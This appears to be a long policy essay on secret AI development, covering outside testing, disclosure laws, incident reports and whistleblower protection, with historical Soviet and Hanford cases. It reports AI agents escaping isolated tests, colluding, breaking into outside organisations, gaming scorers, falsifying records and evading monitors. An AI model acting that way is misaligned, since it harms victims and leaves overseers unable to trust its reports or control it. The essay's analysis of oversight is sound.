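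A model that stayed at the second stage permanently could therefore do some of the company's most sensitive work without any outside testing. The embedded assessors may narrow this gap, since they have access to some internal models, but OpenAI decides which ones.

OpenAI's recent pauses show that an organisation can act on its own warnings, though it may do so slowly. In August, the company revealed that it had stopped some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the new procedure, in which monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must halt the run if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited internet access. Monitors caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 it took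 two and a half hours to stop the work. That seems much longer than the August procedure allowed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This is an improvement, but most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order. A hidden program could install the same switch but might be slower to use it, because it would have no customers, investors or journalists asking why it had not done so.

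The company also wants developers to write safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other dangerous industries use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers have structured safety documents before continuing the most advanced training of a certain type. It describes a full safety case as still an aspiration, since nobody knows how to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

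A hidden program can still write a safety case, but secrecy limits who can reject it. For example, a regulator inside the weapons ministry approved Chernobyl's safety report. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The reviewers in this process are all insiders, and a hidden program would not need to have even this much oversight.

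### What the law requires

California's law on advanced AI (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must periodically send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or require an outside tester.

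The European Union goes further for models on its market. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign the code agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety report before they put such a model on the market, to do some testing during development, and usually to bring in independent evaluators. But the obligations apply mainly to models placed on the European market, so a model that a company keeps entirely to itself can fall outside them. The Act also exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

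These laws may have changed what companies write down more than what they test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for legal compliance, says the company's voluntary framework sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. Both laws also depend on the developer to reveal that a model exists, so they could make an honest company test more carefully but would do little about an undeclared program.

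The US federal government keeps even its arrangements for testing secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued to see it. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had reached an agreement with the group in September and then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) counts 60 withheld pages, seven of them the framework itself.

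Keeping some test questions secret is reasonable, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But a seven-page document probably does not contain many test questions. The testing may be excellent, but outsiders cannot judge it. If the framework has a gap, only the people who wrote it or agreed to work under it can point it out.

### What each kind of hidden program could keep

A program in breach of an agreement could do much of its testing with only its own staff, using published methods. For example, the simulator in the Mythos 5 replay was UK AISI's version of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic had made public. Soviet reactor operators had no such help, because nobody would show them the Leningrad findings. With published methods, a hidden program might catch most ordinary faults. But it would struggle to catch a model that passed its tests by recognising them, because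 nobody with different tests would examine the model. To look harder, the staff would have to divert scarce computing power from other work or risk discovery by getting more.

A classified state project could mostly avoid losing outside testing, because a government institute could test its models in secret. Under the agreement over the Mythos 5 records, a few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic saw the full records, and a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. Cleared reviewers could work the same way to limit exposure. The project would still have fewer and less varied testers than a public model does. Judging by the secrecy around the American framework, the public might not know whether the project had any outside testers.

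A company that keeps a model for its own use has the least excuse for avoiding outside testing, since it could let in testers in confidence with little difficulty, as OpenAI has begun to do. Outside testing now happens mostly around release, but a model that writes the company's own software may be most dangerous before then. A law requiring an independent evaluation before employees could use such a model on real systems would remove most of the difference in testing between hidden and released models, provided the company declared that the model existed.

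## Outside researchers and shared incident reports in AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks thousands of outsiders should be able to study AI companies' unreleased models, which goes far beyond requiring one independent evaluation before a company's staff can use a new model. He gave his reasons in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). A series of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 tested his argument.

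### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that a company will train one before the end of the decade, and he predicts that the company will keep it secret for months while using it to speed up its own research. He guessed that companies were already announcing new capabilities three to nine months after developing them. With AGI, their leaders would have more reasons to wait, including fear of a public backlash, rivals speeding up and a shutdown by the government.

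If only a few teams know about the system, a few dozen people will have to judge whether it is trustworthy. An even smaller group of company leaders and some government officials will read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Outside experts could help, but any of them might leak the secret, so Kokotajlo expects the government to bring in very few.

He also thinks the people in charge will lean towards reassurance, because they will not want to believe they have been taking huge risks. He makes this point mostly in a footnote and offers little evidence for it, but it is plausible, since many of the people Chernov and colleagues interviewed described superiors who did not want to hear about problems.

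Kokotajlo's last premise is that some faults conceal themselves, since a capable AI system with the wrong goals might act to stop its developers from noticing. He expects at least a few such faults in a hurried project and thinks a single one could be catastrophic. He concludes that the most likely result of secrecy is a superhuman system that is misaligned, meaning it does not do what it should, while the people in charge believe it is safe. He gives rough percentages for the ways this could happen, but they add up to only 95 and include two types he never defines.

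Kokotajlo proposes that AI companies publish a great deal about their models but keep the weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Companies would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once a model reached an agreed score, its developer would have to publish its best internal results on every important capability. The company would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was using internally, publish a safety case and invite criticism. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he expects the Chinese government to find out anyway. He points out that the Soviet Union found out about the wartime American bomb project, which was kept secret from Congress.

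He estimates that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to checking safety cases, searching models for faults and working on alignment. He does not show how he got this figure, but a simple headcount can give a ratio in that range. If 30 insiders did this work full time and 10,000 outsiders each spent one working day a month on it, the outsiders would contribute as much time as about 500 full-time staff, or about 17 times as much as the insiders. They would find fewer than 17 times as many faults, however, if most of them tried the same things.

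### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many of their tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face noticed the attack and cut off the intruders, then announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about agents interfering with OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced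 on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI might have worked this out alone, since its own alert began the search. But the victim's records confirmed the link within a day.

The company had also missed earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and late that month an internal team saw some of this activity along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June security staff traced an alert to the same cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop. After an outage on 4 July, investigators found that agents had taken control of the service that supplied their software. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand how much the agents were communicating.

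These weeks resemble the incubation period that Turner found before disasters. OpenAI lost track of the warnings much as any large organisation might. Hiding the program from outsiders does not explain why staff who had seen the warnings failed to act on them.

### What METR's investigators added

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

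The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In July OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. But METR found that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it. They assumed that OpenAI would also check how they had got their answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked and pass off their cheating as honest work. OpenAI was not running any such check, so they could have submitted the answers straight away and passed.

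The motive matters for preventing another attack. A company that thinks its agents were stealing answers will protect the answers better, but these agents already had the answers and were trying to make their records misleading. Safety staff depend on those records. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators studied, agents had falsified part of their account of what they had done. All of these cases were small and easy to spot, and were apparently trials. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, wrote in a summary that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer.

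Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. METR's investigators did not print them in full either, but they reported that the instructions clearly told the agents to use one particular method and warned that any other would fail, so the agents had not simply misunderstood the task.

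OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, and the agreed questions did not cover whether its safeguards had worked or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not study the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which went on after those dates. They also could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the activity. OpenAI had blocked access to that model, even for its own researchers. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though METR says the text notes any removal that was important to the conclusions.

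METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced decisions about drafting and redaction. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". He wanted dozens of people with no relationship to the company to investigate for as long as they needed.

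Still, OpenAI widened the access when the investigators asked. They had planned to spend two days there with about 285 records the company had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them nearly all the relevant records. A company has some reason to widen access when investigators are going to publish their complaints.

### Incidents that came out late

Less than two weeks after the two reports appeared, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over part of DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months from mid-May, exchanging advice on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, came across the activity in late August while searching the internet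 for traces of unauthorised agents.

OpenAI had apparently known about the incident for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said the case was similar to ones it had already shared. That is a weak reason for not disclosing it, because people need to see repeated incidents to recognise a pattern, and OpenAI had kept METR from investigating whether there was one.

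OpenAI had a stronger case when it complained that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. Nolan found no American law that required OpenAI to report this one. The European Union's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a wiki full of agents fits neither category neatly. The European Commission said that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when.

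Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who looked for further cases and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Much of this is unconfirmed, and they could not tell which company's agents had used most of the sites.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six cases. A month later it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company rated two of these "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them.

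After the Hugging Face break-in, but before the wiki story broke, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of any other such cases. Nolan reports that, according to Ryan, the company refused to answer.

Anthropic also disclosed incidents late. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes break-ins by its models at three organisations, the earliest in April. In one case, Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed anything.

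Open developers therefore took anywhere from about a week to several months to tell the people affected, or the public, what their models had done. That is slow for a company whose agents may still be running, but far faster than the official admissions about Sverdlovsk and Mayak. The comparison favors the AI companies, though, because it leaves out anything they have yet to disclose. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases from several developers, warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed.

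### How well Kokotajlo's argument holds up

These incidents support his claim that outsiders find things insiders miss or keep quiet about. Three visitors corrected the explanation of the Hugging Face attack in six days, and two people with no access to OpenAI exposed the takeover of the wiki. METR's success depended on the company's private records, which it needed to understand why the agents acted as they did, whereas Von Arx and Byrd succeeded because they could look wherever they liked.

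The number of researchers may matter less than Kokotajlo's estimate suggests. If OpenAI had given 10,000 outsiders access to the research model in June, some of them might have seen it cheat on impossible tasks. They would probably not have discovered the message boards, which arose because thousands of agents shared OpenAI's systems. To find those, they would have needed records of what the company's own agents were doing, which Kokotajlo's proposals do not include. METR has since called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, which would fill much of this gap.

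"Brainpower" is also harder to count than it was in 2025, because AI models now do much of the reading. The records of the attack were so long that METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse them. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and found that its analysis often repeated the agents' account uncritically. In one case, its description of an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's private code didn't make clear that the change was malicious. A hidden program could also use AI models to expand its reviews, but it would probably use its own models and have fewer people to notice when a model's review was too lenient.

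The evidence on biased leaders is mixed. OpenAI's silence about the wiki fits Kokotajlo's picture, but it may have missed the warnings before July more through confusion than wishful thinking. Anthropic looked for bad news and published it, though it also interpreted the three break-ins fairly kindly. It called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access when they did. That explains why the models at first took real companies for part of the exercise, but not why one of them carried on after recognising that its target was real.

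### Whether a hidden program could learn from everyone else

One objection to Kokotajlo is that a hidden program can read what everyone else publishes without having to share anything in return. Its staff could learn from METR's report not to give agents impossible tasks or let thousands of them share one service. As far as the published record shows, the Soviet Union did not try to stop its engineers from reading about Western criticality accidents.

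Anthropic's experience shows how useful such reading can be. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests. By the next day it had found all three break-ins. A hidden program could also have searched its records in response to the announcement, without telling anyone.

Anthropic found a different fault from the one OpenAI had described. OpenAI's agents had used an unknown software flaw to escape, while Anthropic and a testing partner had left internet access on because of a misunderstanding. OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic a reason to look, but Anthropic still had to find out for itself what its models had done.

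The models also behaved differently from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it wasn't. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, as Anthropic points out, but they make it risky to assume that a published study of one model will describe another. A hidden program would be relying on such studies to judge a model that no outsider had examined.

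The objection also works best if only one program is hidden. Suppose there are ten developers, each with one instructive incident a year, and the open ones publish theirs. If one developer hides, it still learns from all ten incidents, while the others learn from nine. If eight hide, each of them learns from three incidents, its own and the two published ones, while the open developers learn from only those two. A developer that hides loses no lessons itself, but it deprives every other developer of one.

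A real loss could be larger than one lesson in ten, because a single report can lead other developers to find incidents of their own. If OpenAI had kept the Hugging Face attack secret, Anthropic would have had no particular reason to search its records that week, and its victims might still not know. Chernobyl's operators were in a similar position after the Leningrad accident, except that their own government withheld the findings.

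Some hidden programs could still pass on warnings. Companies anonymously shared two of the incidents in METR's collection, so a company could report what went wrong with an unreleased model without revealing much about it. A classified state project could send a warning through its cleared reviewers, who could remove sensitive details. Even an anonymous report would be dangerous for a program in breach of an agreement, because inspectors who could not match the incident to any known developer would start looking for an unknown one.

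## Whistleblowers in hidden programs

A single employee can also get a warning out of a hidden program without its leaders' permission. A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command. Whistleblowers have to know about the danger, reach someone who can act on the report, and have enough protection to be willing to come forward.

Hidden programs make it harder for workers to recognise a problem, report it and be willing to report it. Under compartmentalisation, an engineer who sees an AI model misbehave may not know that other teams have seen the same thing, or that the whole project breaks a treaty. Secrecy laws forbid the engineer to tell a journalist or an ordinary regulator, and most of the people who may legally hear the report work for the program. Managers also choose staff for loyalty, so fewer people want to report problems, and their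 colleagues may see reporting as betrayal. At Mayak, vetted workers also had good housing and well-stocked shops, which they could lose by speaking out.

A Russian chemist and an American auditor both tried to report dangers in weapons programs, six years apart.

### Vil Mirzayanov and the secret nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov worked for 27 years at a Moscow chemistry institute that developed chemical weapons. His wife told the Los Angeles Times (*Jailed Russian Chemist Is Free-Speech Hero*, 1992) that he had signed an oath of silence when he joined, and that even naming his workplace counted as revealing a state secret. He came to head the institute's counterintelligence department, which protected its secrets by checking the surrounding air and water for traces that foreign spies might detect. Through this work, he reportedly found toxic chemicals at 80 times the safe level.

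Staff at the institute had good reason to keep quiet about accidents. Waller's *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, written in late 1993, describes how the institute's leaders wanted to finish testing a new nerve agent in time to compete for the 1987 Lenin Prize, so they pressed the chemists to skip precautions and run tests in weather the rules forbade. The agent leaked and poisoned a chemist, Andrei Zheleznyakov. He avoided the institute's medical unit because staff there regarded reporting a poisoning as almost treason against the boss who would take the blame. His colleagues got him to a hospital anyway. The KGB told the doctors that he had eaten a bad sausage and had them sign a confidentiality pledge. Zheleznyakov received a disability pension on condition that he say nothing.

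According to Waller, the scientists who later went public had first tried to work through the system, but they could not bypass their superiors to reach Russia's elected leaders. Mirzayanov's co-author, the chemist Lev Fyodorov, believed that the generals were running the program without the knowledge of President Yeltsin, who had the most power to stop it.

Mirzayanov's first article, in a Moscow tabloid in 1991, drew no reaction from the West, but his superiors noticed it, and the institute dismissed him in February 1992. That September he and Fyodorov wrote in the weekly *Moscow News* that the institute had developed a nerve agent deadlier than any known before, and had kept working on it into that year while the government was telling other countries it had stopped making such weapons. The agent belonged to a family called Novichok, or "newcomer". Arab News' *The scientist who leaked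 Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'* (2018) reports that the two men also warned about poor safety at the institute. Less than two weeks before the article appeared, negotiators in Geneva had agreed on the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons.

Security officers arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October. Chemical weapons were not on Russia's list of state secrets at the time, so the prime minister added them retroactively in March 1993, according to an article by David Wise reprinted in Moynihan's *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas* (1994). A reporter who covered the case recalled in the NZ Herald that the details of the charge were secret even from Mirzayanov. He was jailed a second time for refusing to attend his closed trial, and spent about 40 days in prison in total. His family lived on small grants from human rights groups. Prosecutors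 dropped the case in March 1994, after protests from Western governments and scientists. The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov* reports that he then won 30 million roubles (about $15,000) in compensation, but a higher court overturned the award a month later.

The prosecution helped confirm what Mirzayanov had written, because charging him with revealing secrets implied that the secrets were real. Proekt's *The Secret Folio* (2018) quotes a letter in which the head of the Russian General Staff complained that Mirzayanov had revealed details that Russia would not give other countries in its future treaty declarations. The letter suggests that the army was already deciding what to leave out, although a treaty declaration need not contain every technical detail.

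Mirzayanov may have been wrong that Novichok was a binary weapon, in which two fairly harmless chemicals mix on the way to the target. Vladimir Uglev, who first made the most successful of the agents, told Proekt that the binary version had failed and that the generals had deceived the Soviet leadership about it. Mirzayanov's work had been measuring emissions, not designing weapons. A whistleblower in a compartmentalised program can know its purpose but misjudge its progress, which gives officials something to deny.

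### Casey Ruud at Hanford

Hanford, the American plutonium works in Washington state, was classified rather than hidden. Casey Ruud looked for faults there as an auditor for Rockwell, which ran the site for the Department of Energy. He found inspectors without the right certificates and welds that were too small. In 1986 he advised his superiors to shut down two plutonium factories, and they ignored him.

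Ruud gave his findings to a newspaper. The Seattle Times' *Whistle-Blower Becomes Watchdog* (1994) says that both factories closed within days of the newspaper's stories. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Whistleblower's Fight Winds Down*, only one closed immediately, while the other underwent a safety investigation. Rockwell lost its contract partly because of what Ruud had revealed, and Westinghouse took over in June 1987.

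That October he testified to a congressional subcommittee. One incident it examined took place in 1985, when the governor of Washington toured Hanford after a serious contamination accident. A contractor had taken down the radiation warning signs along the governor's route so that he would not find out.

Westinghouse laid Ruud off four months after he testified. He complained to the Department of Labor under laws that protect nuclear and environmental whistleblowers, and in May 1988 the department ordered the company to take him back. He settled for $115,000 instead. The first version of the settlement forbade him to talk to anyone about safety at Westinghouse unless a court or Congress summoned him. The Department of Energy had that clause removed.

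Ruud later found work at a weapons site in South Carolina, which Westinghouse also ran. In January 1991 the company gave him five minutes to leave, and an armed guard walked him off the site. In *Casey Ruud v. Westinghouse Hanford Company* (1997), nearly ten years after the layoff, the U.S. Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board refused to approve the old settlement and sent the case back to a judge to decide what the company owed him. Taxpayers were paying for Westinghouse's legal defence under an arrangement dating from the Second World War.

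Ruud's colleague James Simpkin, who had testified with him, kept his job but lost his duties. An executive told him that he "had gone outside the system", and the company screened his mail and telephone calls. In 1991 The New York Times reported that the Department of Energy's inspector general had found illegal surveillance at the weapons plants. Its targets included Hanford employees who had complained publicly about safety.

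Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, wanted to show that her department valued whistleblowers, and in 1994 it hired Ruud to oversee Westinghouse's work on Hanford's waste tanks. High Country News (1997) reports that in 1995 he and the geophysicist John Brodeur found that waste from leaking tanks had reached the groundwater. Managers had always said that the leaks did not spread that far, and security rules had kept most of the tanks' problems from the public. A panel of outside experts upheld the finding. But Ruud's position depended on O'Leary, and within weeks of her leaving office he went back to his old job with the state government.

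### What the two men achieved

Ruud got at least one dangerous factory closed within days, and later helped correct a mistaken belief about the waste under Hanford. Mirzayanov's article does not appear to have closed anything. Zheleznyakov and Uglev went public after him, and Uglev also lost his job, despite having immunity from prosecution as a local councillor. Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and never declared the Novichok agents, according to CISSM's *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (2019).

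In 2018 attackers used one of the agents to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Mirzayanov had published formulas by then, so the poison was not completely unknown. The Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* (2019) reports that the treaty's members added the agents to their list of banned substances in November 2019, 27 years after his article.

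Both men lost their jobs, but only Mirzayanov went to prison, partly because the laws differed. Ruud could go to a labour department that had power over his employer, and Congress wanted to hear from him. The people who could have acted on Mirzayanov's report were either prosecuting him or, perhaps, unaware of the program.

They also revealed different kinds of things. The American government could replace a bad weld and go on making plutonium, but Russia could not publicly clean up the air around Mirzayanov's institute without explaining what the institute made. An employee's report of a fault that would embarrass the managers of a classified program may end a forbidden one.

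### Legal protection for AI staff

OpenAI had a clause much like the one Westinghouse wanted from Ruud. The public learned in May 2024 that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo was one of those who refused. OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements.

The next month he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not illegal. They asked companies to give up such agreements and to create an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for staff who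 went public after other channels had failed.

California's SB 53 gave them some of this. It protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. Other employees have to rely on California's older law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. Neither law protects someone who goes to a newspaper, as Ruud did successfully.

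The European Union's general law on whistleblowers has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports. The law also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. However, it covers breaches of the Act, not every danger an employee might see.

No U.S. federal whistleblower law is written specifically for AI staff. The Senate's bipartisan *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect staff who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, and anyone punished for doing so could win back their job and double their lost pay. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, says that 22 groups back the bill and that companies' alleged use of restrictive agreements discourages staff from reporting. But the bill had not moved since its introduction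 in May 2025, according to a June 2026 update of Legisletter's *S. 1792*. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

These laws give little help to people doing classified work. SB 53 excludes lawful activities of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and a state cannot permit anyone to disclose federal secrets. The European law leaves national rules on classified information in place. American intelligence staff have a separate route, through an inspector general to the intelligence committees of Congress, and staff on an AI project inside an intelligence agency could use it. This route can fail when the government doesn't like the report. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint from Congress for weeks, although the inspector general had judged it urgent and credible.

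Domestic law gives almost no protection to staff who expose their own state's secret breach of an agreement. The government they are exposing is the one that would have to enforce that protection, and Mirzayanov's case shows that it can rewrite the list of secrets after the arrest.

### Whistleblowers as a means of verification

People who design AI agreements have therefore looked to other countries to protect whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes guaranteed asylum for people who report violations, and reporting channels that work even under heavy state surveillance. It rates such programs as highly feasible and ready within a year. The paperwork may be that feasible, but an engineer would still have to get out of the country, probably with a family, and asylum would not protect parents who stayed behind.

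Inspectors want whistleblowers because much of what an AI agreement might forbid is hard to see. Satellites can find a large computing centre, but they can't show what its chips are calculating or detect a new training method that needs fewer chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, gives banned research and chips diverted from monitoring as examples of what an insider could report. (Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people.) Inspectors can use even a vague report to decide which building to visit.

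The drafters also expect whistleblowers to deter violations, since a government that fears exposure may decide not to cheat. They add that people working on a secret project may be frightened of superintelligence. Mirzayanov took the risk out of conscience, telling Wise, "It occurred to me that I was engaged in a criminal enterprise." A researcher who thinks the project might kill everyone also has a selfish motive to speak out, which makes this fear a good reason for hope.

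*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats whistleblowers as one of three ways to get information from people, along with formal interviews and national intelligence. It suggests that a whistleblower program set up with the state's cooperation would work better than waiting for someone to come forward, because it could include regular meetings in person. If inspectors interview every engineer alone on neutral ground, the one who talks doesn't stand out. But a state that intends to cheat can choose which engineers the inspectors know about.

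They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. An AI whistleblower might therefore end up talking to a foreign spy service. Many people who would report a danger to an inspector would refuse to do that, and their own country would call it treason.

Using safety reports to enforce a treaty can discourage staff in forbidden projects from raising safety concerns at all. Suppose an engineer in such a project finds that its model is deceiving its testers, and nobody inside will listen. If she tells an outsider, she may prevent a disaster, but she will also reveal that the project exists. Its leaders will then want to stop her both because they dislike bad news and because they want the project to survive. They may start to treat any safety complaint as a sign that someone is about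 to go to outsiders. Staff who notice this will stop complaining even to their own managers, and the project will lose warnings it could have handled internally.

Sensible leaders of a hidden program might promptly fix the problems their staff report, which would remove one of the main reasons staff have to go outside the program. Ruud went to the press after his managers had ignored him, and by Waller's account the Russian chemists did so after making no progress inside the system. Prompt fixes would not satisfy an engineer who objects to the whole project, and they require managers to accept delays because of reports from people they may not trust. But they are probably the best way to make a forbidden program both safer and better hidden.

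### Whether large projects leak anyway

One objection is that big secrets come out, as Kokotajlo noted of the wartime bomb project, and that enough people work on advanced AI that somebody would surely talk.

The Soviet record is less encouraging. The biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, but its first senior scientist to defect did so in 1989, 14 years after the treaty it violated took effect. Chemists made the first Novichok agents in the 1970s, and Mirzayanov later wrote that hundreds of scientists took part in the deception. Medvedev's account of the Mayak explosion appeared 19 years after the event. These examples include only secrets that got out, so the average secret may last longer. A leak after 14 years would be of little use against an AI project that needed only two or three years.

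Automation could make leaks even rarer. AI models already write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research, so a future project might need far fewer people. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose each insider has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the project in any year, independently of the others.

| People who know | Chance of exposure within six months | Chance of exposure within three years |
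| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 22% | 78% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 3% |

A hidden program with 500 people will probably be exposed within three years, but its leaders could keep only the 50 they trusted most, and the secret would then probably hold.

But those 50 would understand more of the project than the 500 did, because a small staff is harder to compartmentalise. If that raised each person's yearly chance of exposing the project to one in 200, the chance of exposure within three years would be 53 per cent. This calculation does not include the possibility that people who know each other may persuade one another to speak or to stay silent.

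The models that replace the staff could in principle refuse to take part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes the idea that states agree to train their models not to help anyone violate a treaty, and that inspectors check this by re-running part of the training. This might stop a violator who depended on a declared developer's model. But a state that trained its own model in secret could leave out the training to refuse, and inspectors would not know there was any training to re-run.

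## Whether driving AI work into hiding raises or lowers the total risk

An international agreement to limit AI development would probably stop many of the programs it covered, but some governments or companies might continue in secret, with fewer outside safety checks. The total risk would depend on how many programs stopped and how much more dangerous the hidden ones became. Some researchers argue that secrecy also has safety benefits, because rivals who cannot see each other's work may race less.

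### Racing against unseen rivals

The best-known version of this argument is a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

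Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

For each of three conditions, the researchers looked for the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own (a Nash equilibrium).

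If the teams do not know even their own capabilities, they all choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so it gains *dse*/*µ* on average. But if it wins, the chance of disaster is higher by *d*, so it loses *d*/*n* on average. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

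If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more precautions because they expect to win, and weak teams skimp on them to improve their chances. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, so the danger comes from races in which even the best team is weak.

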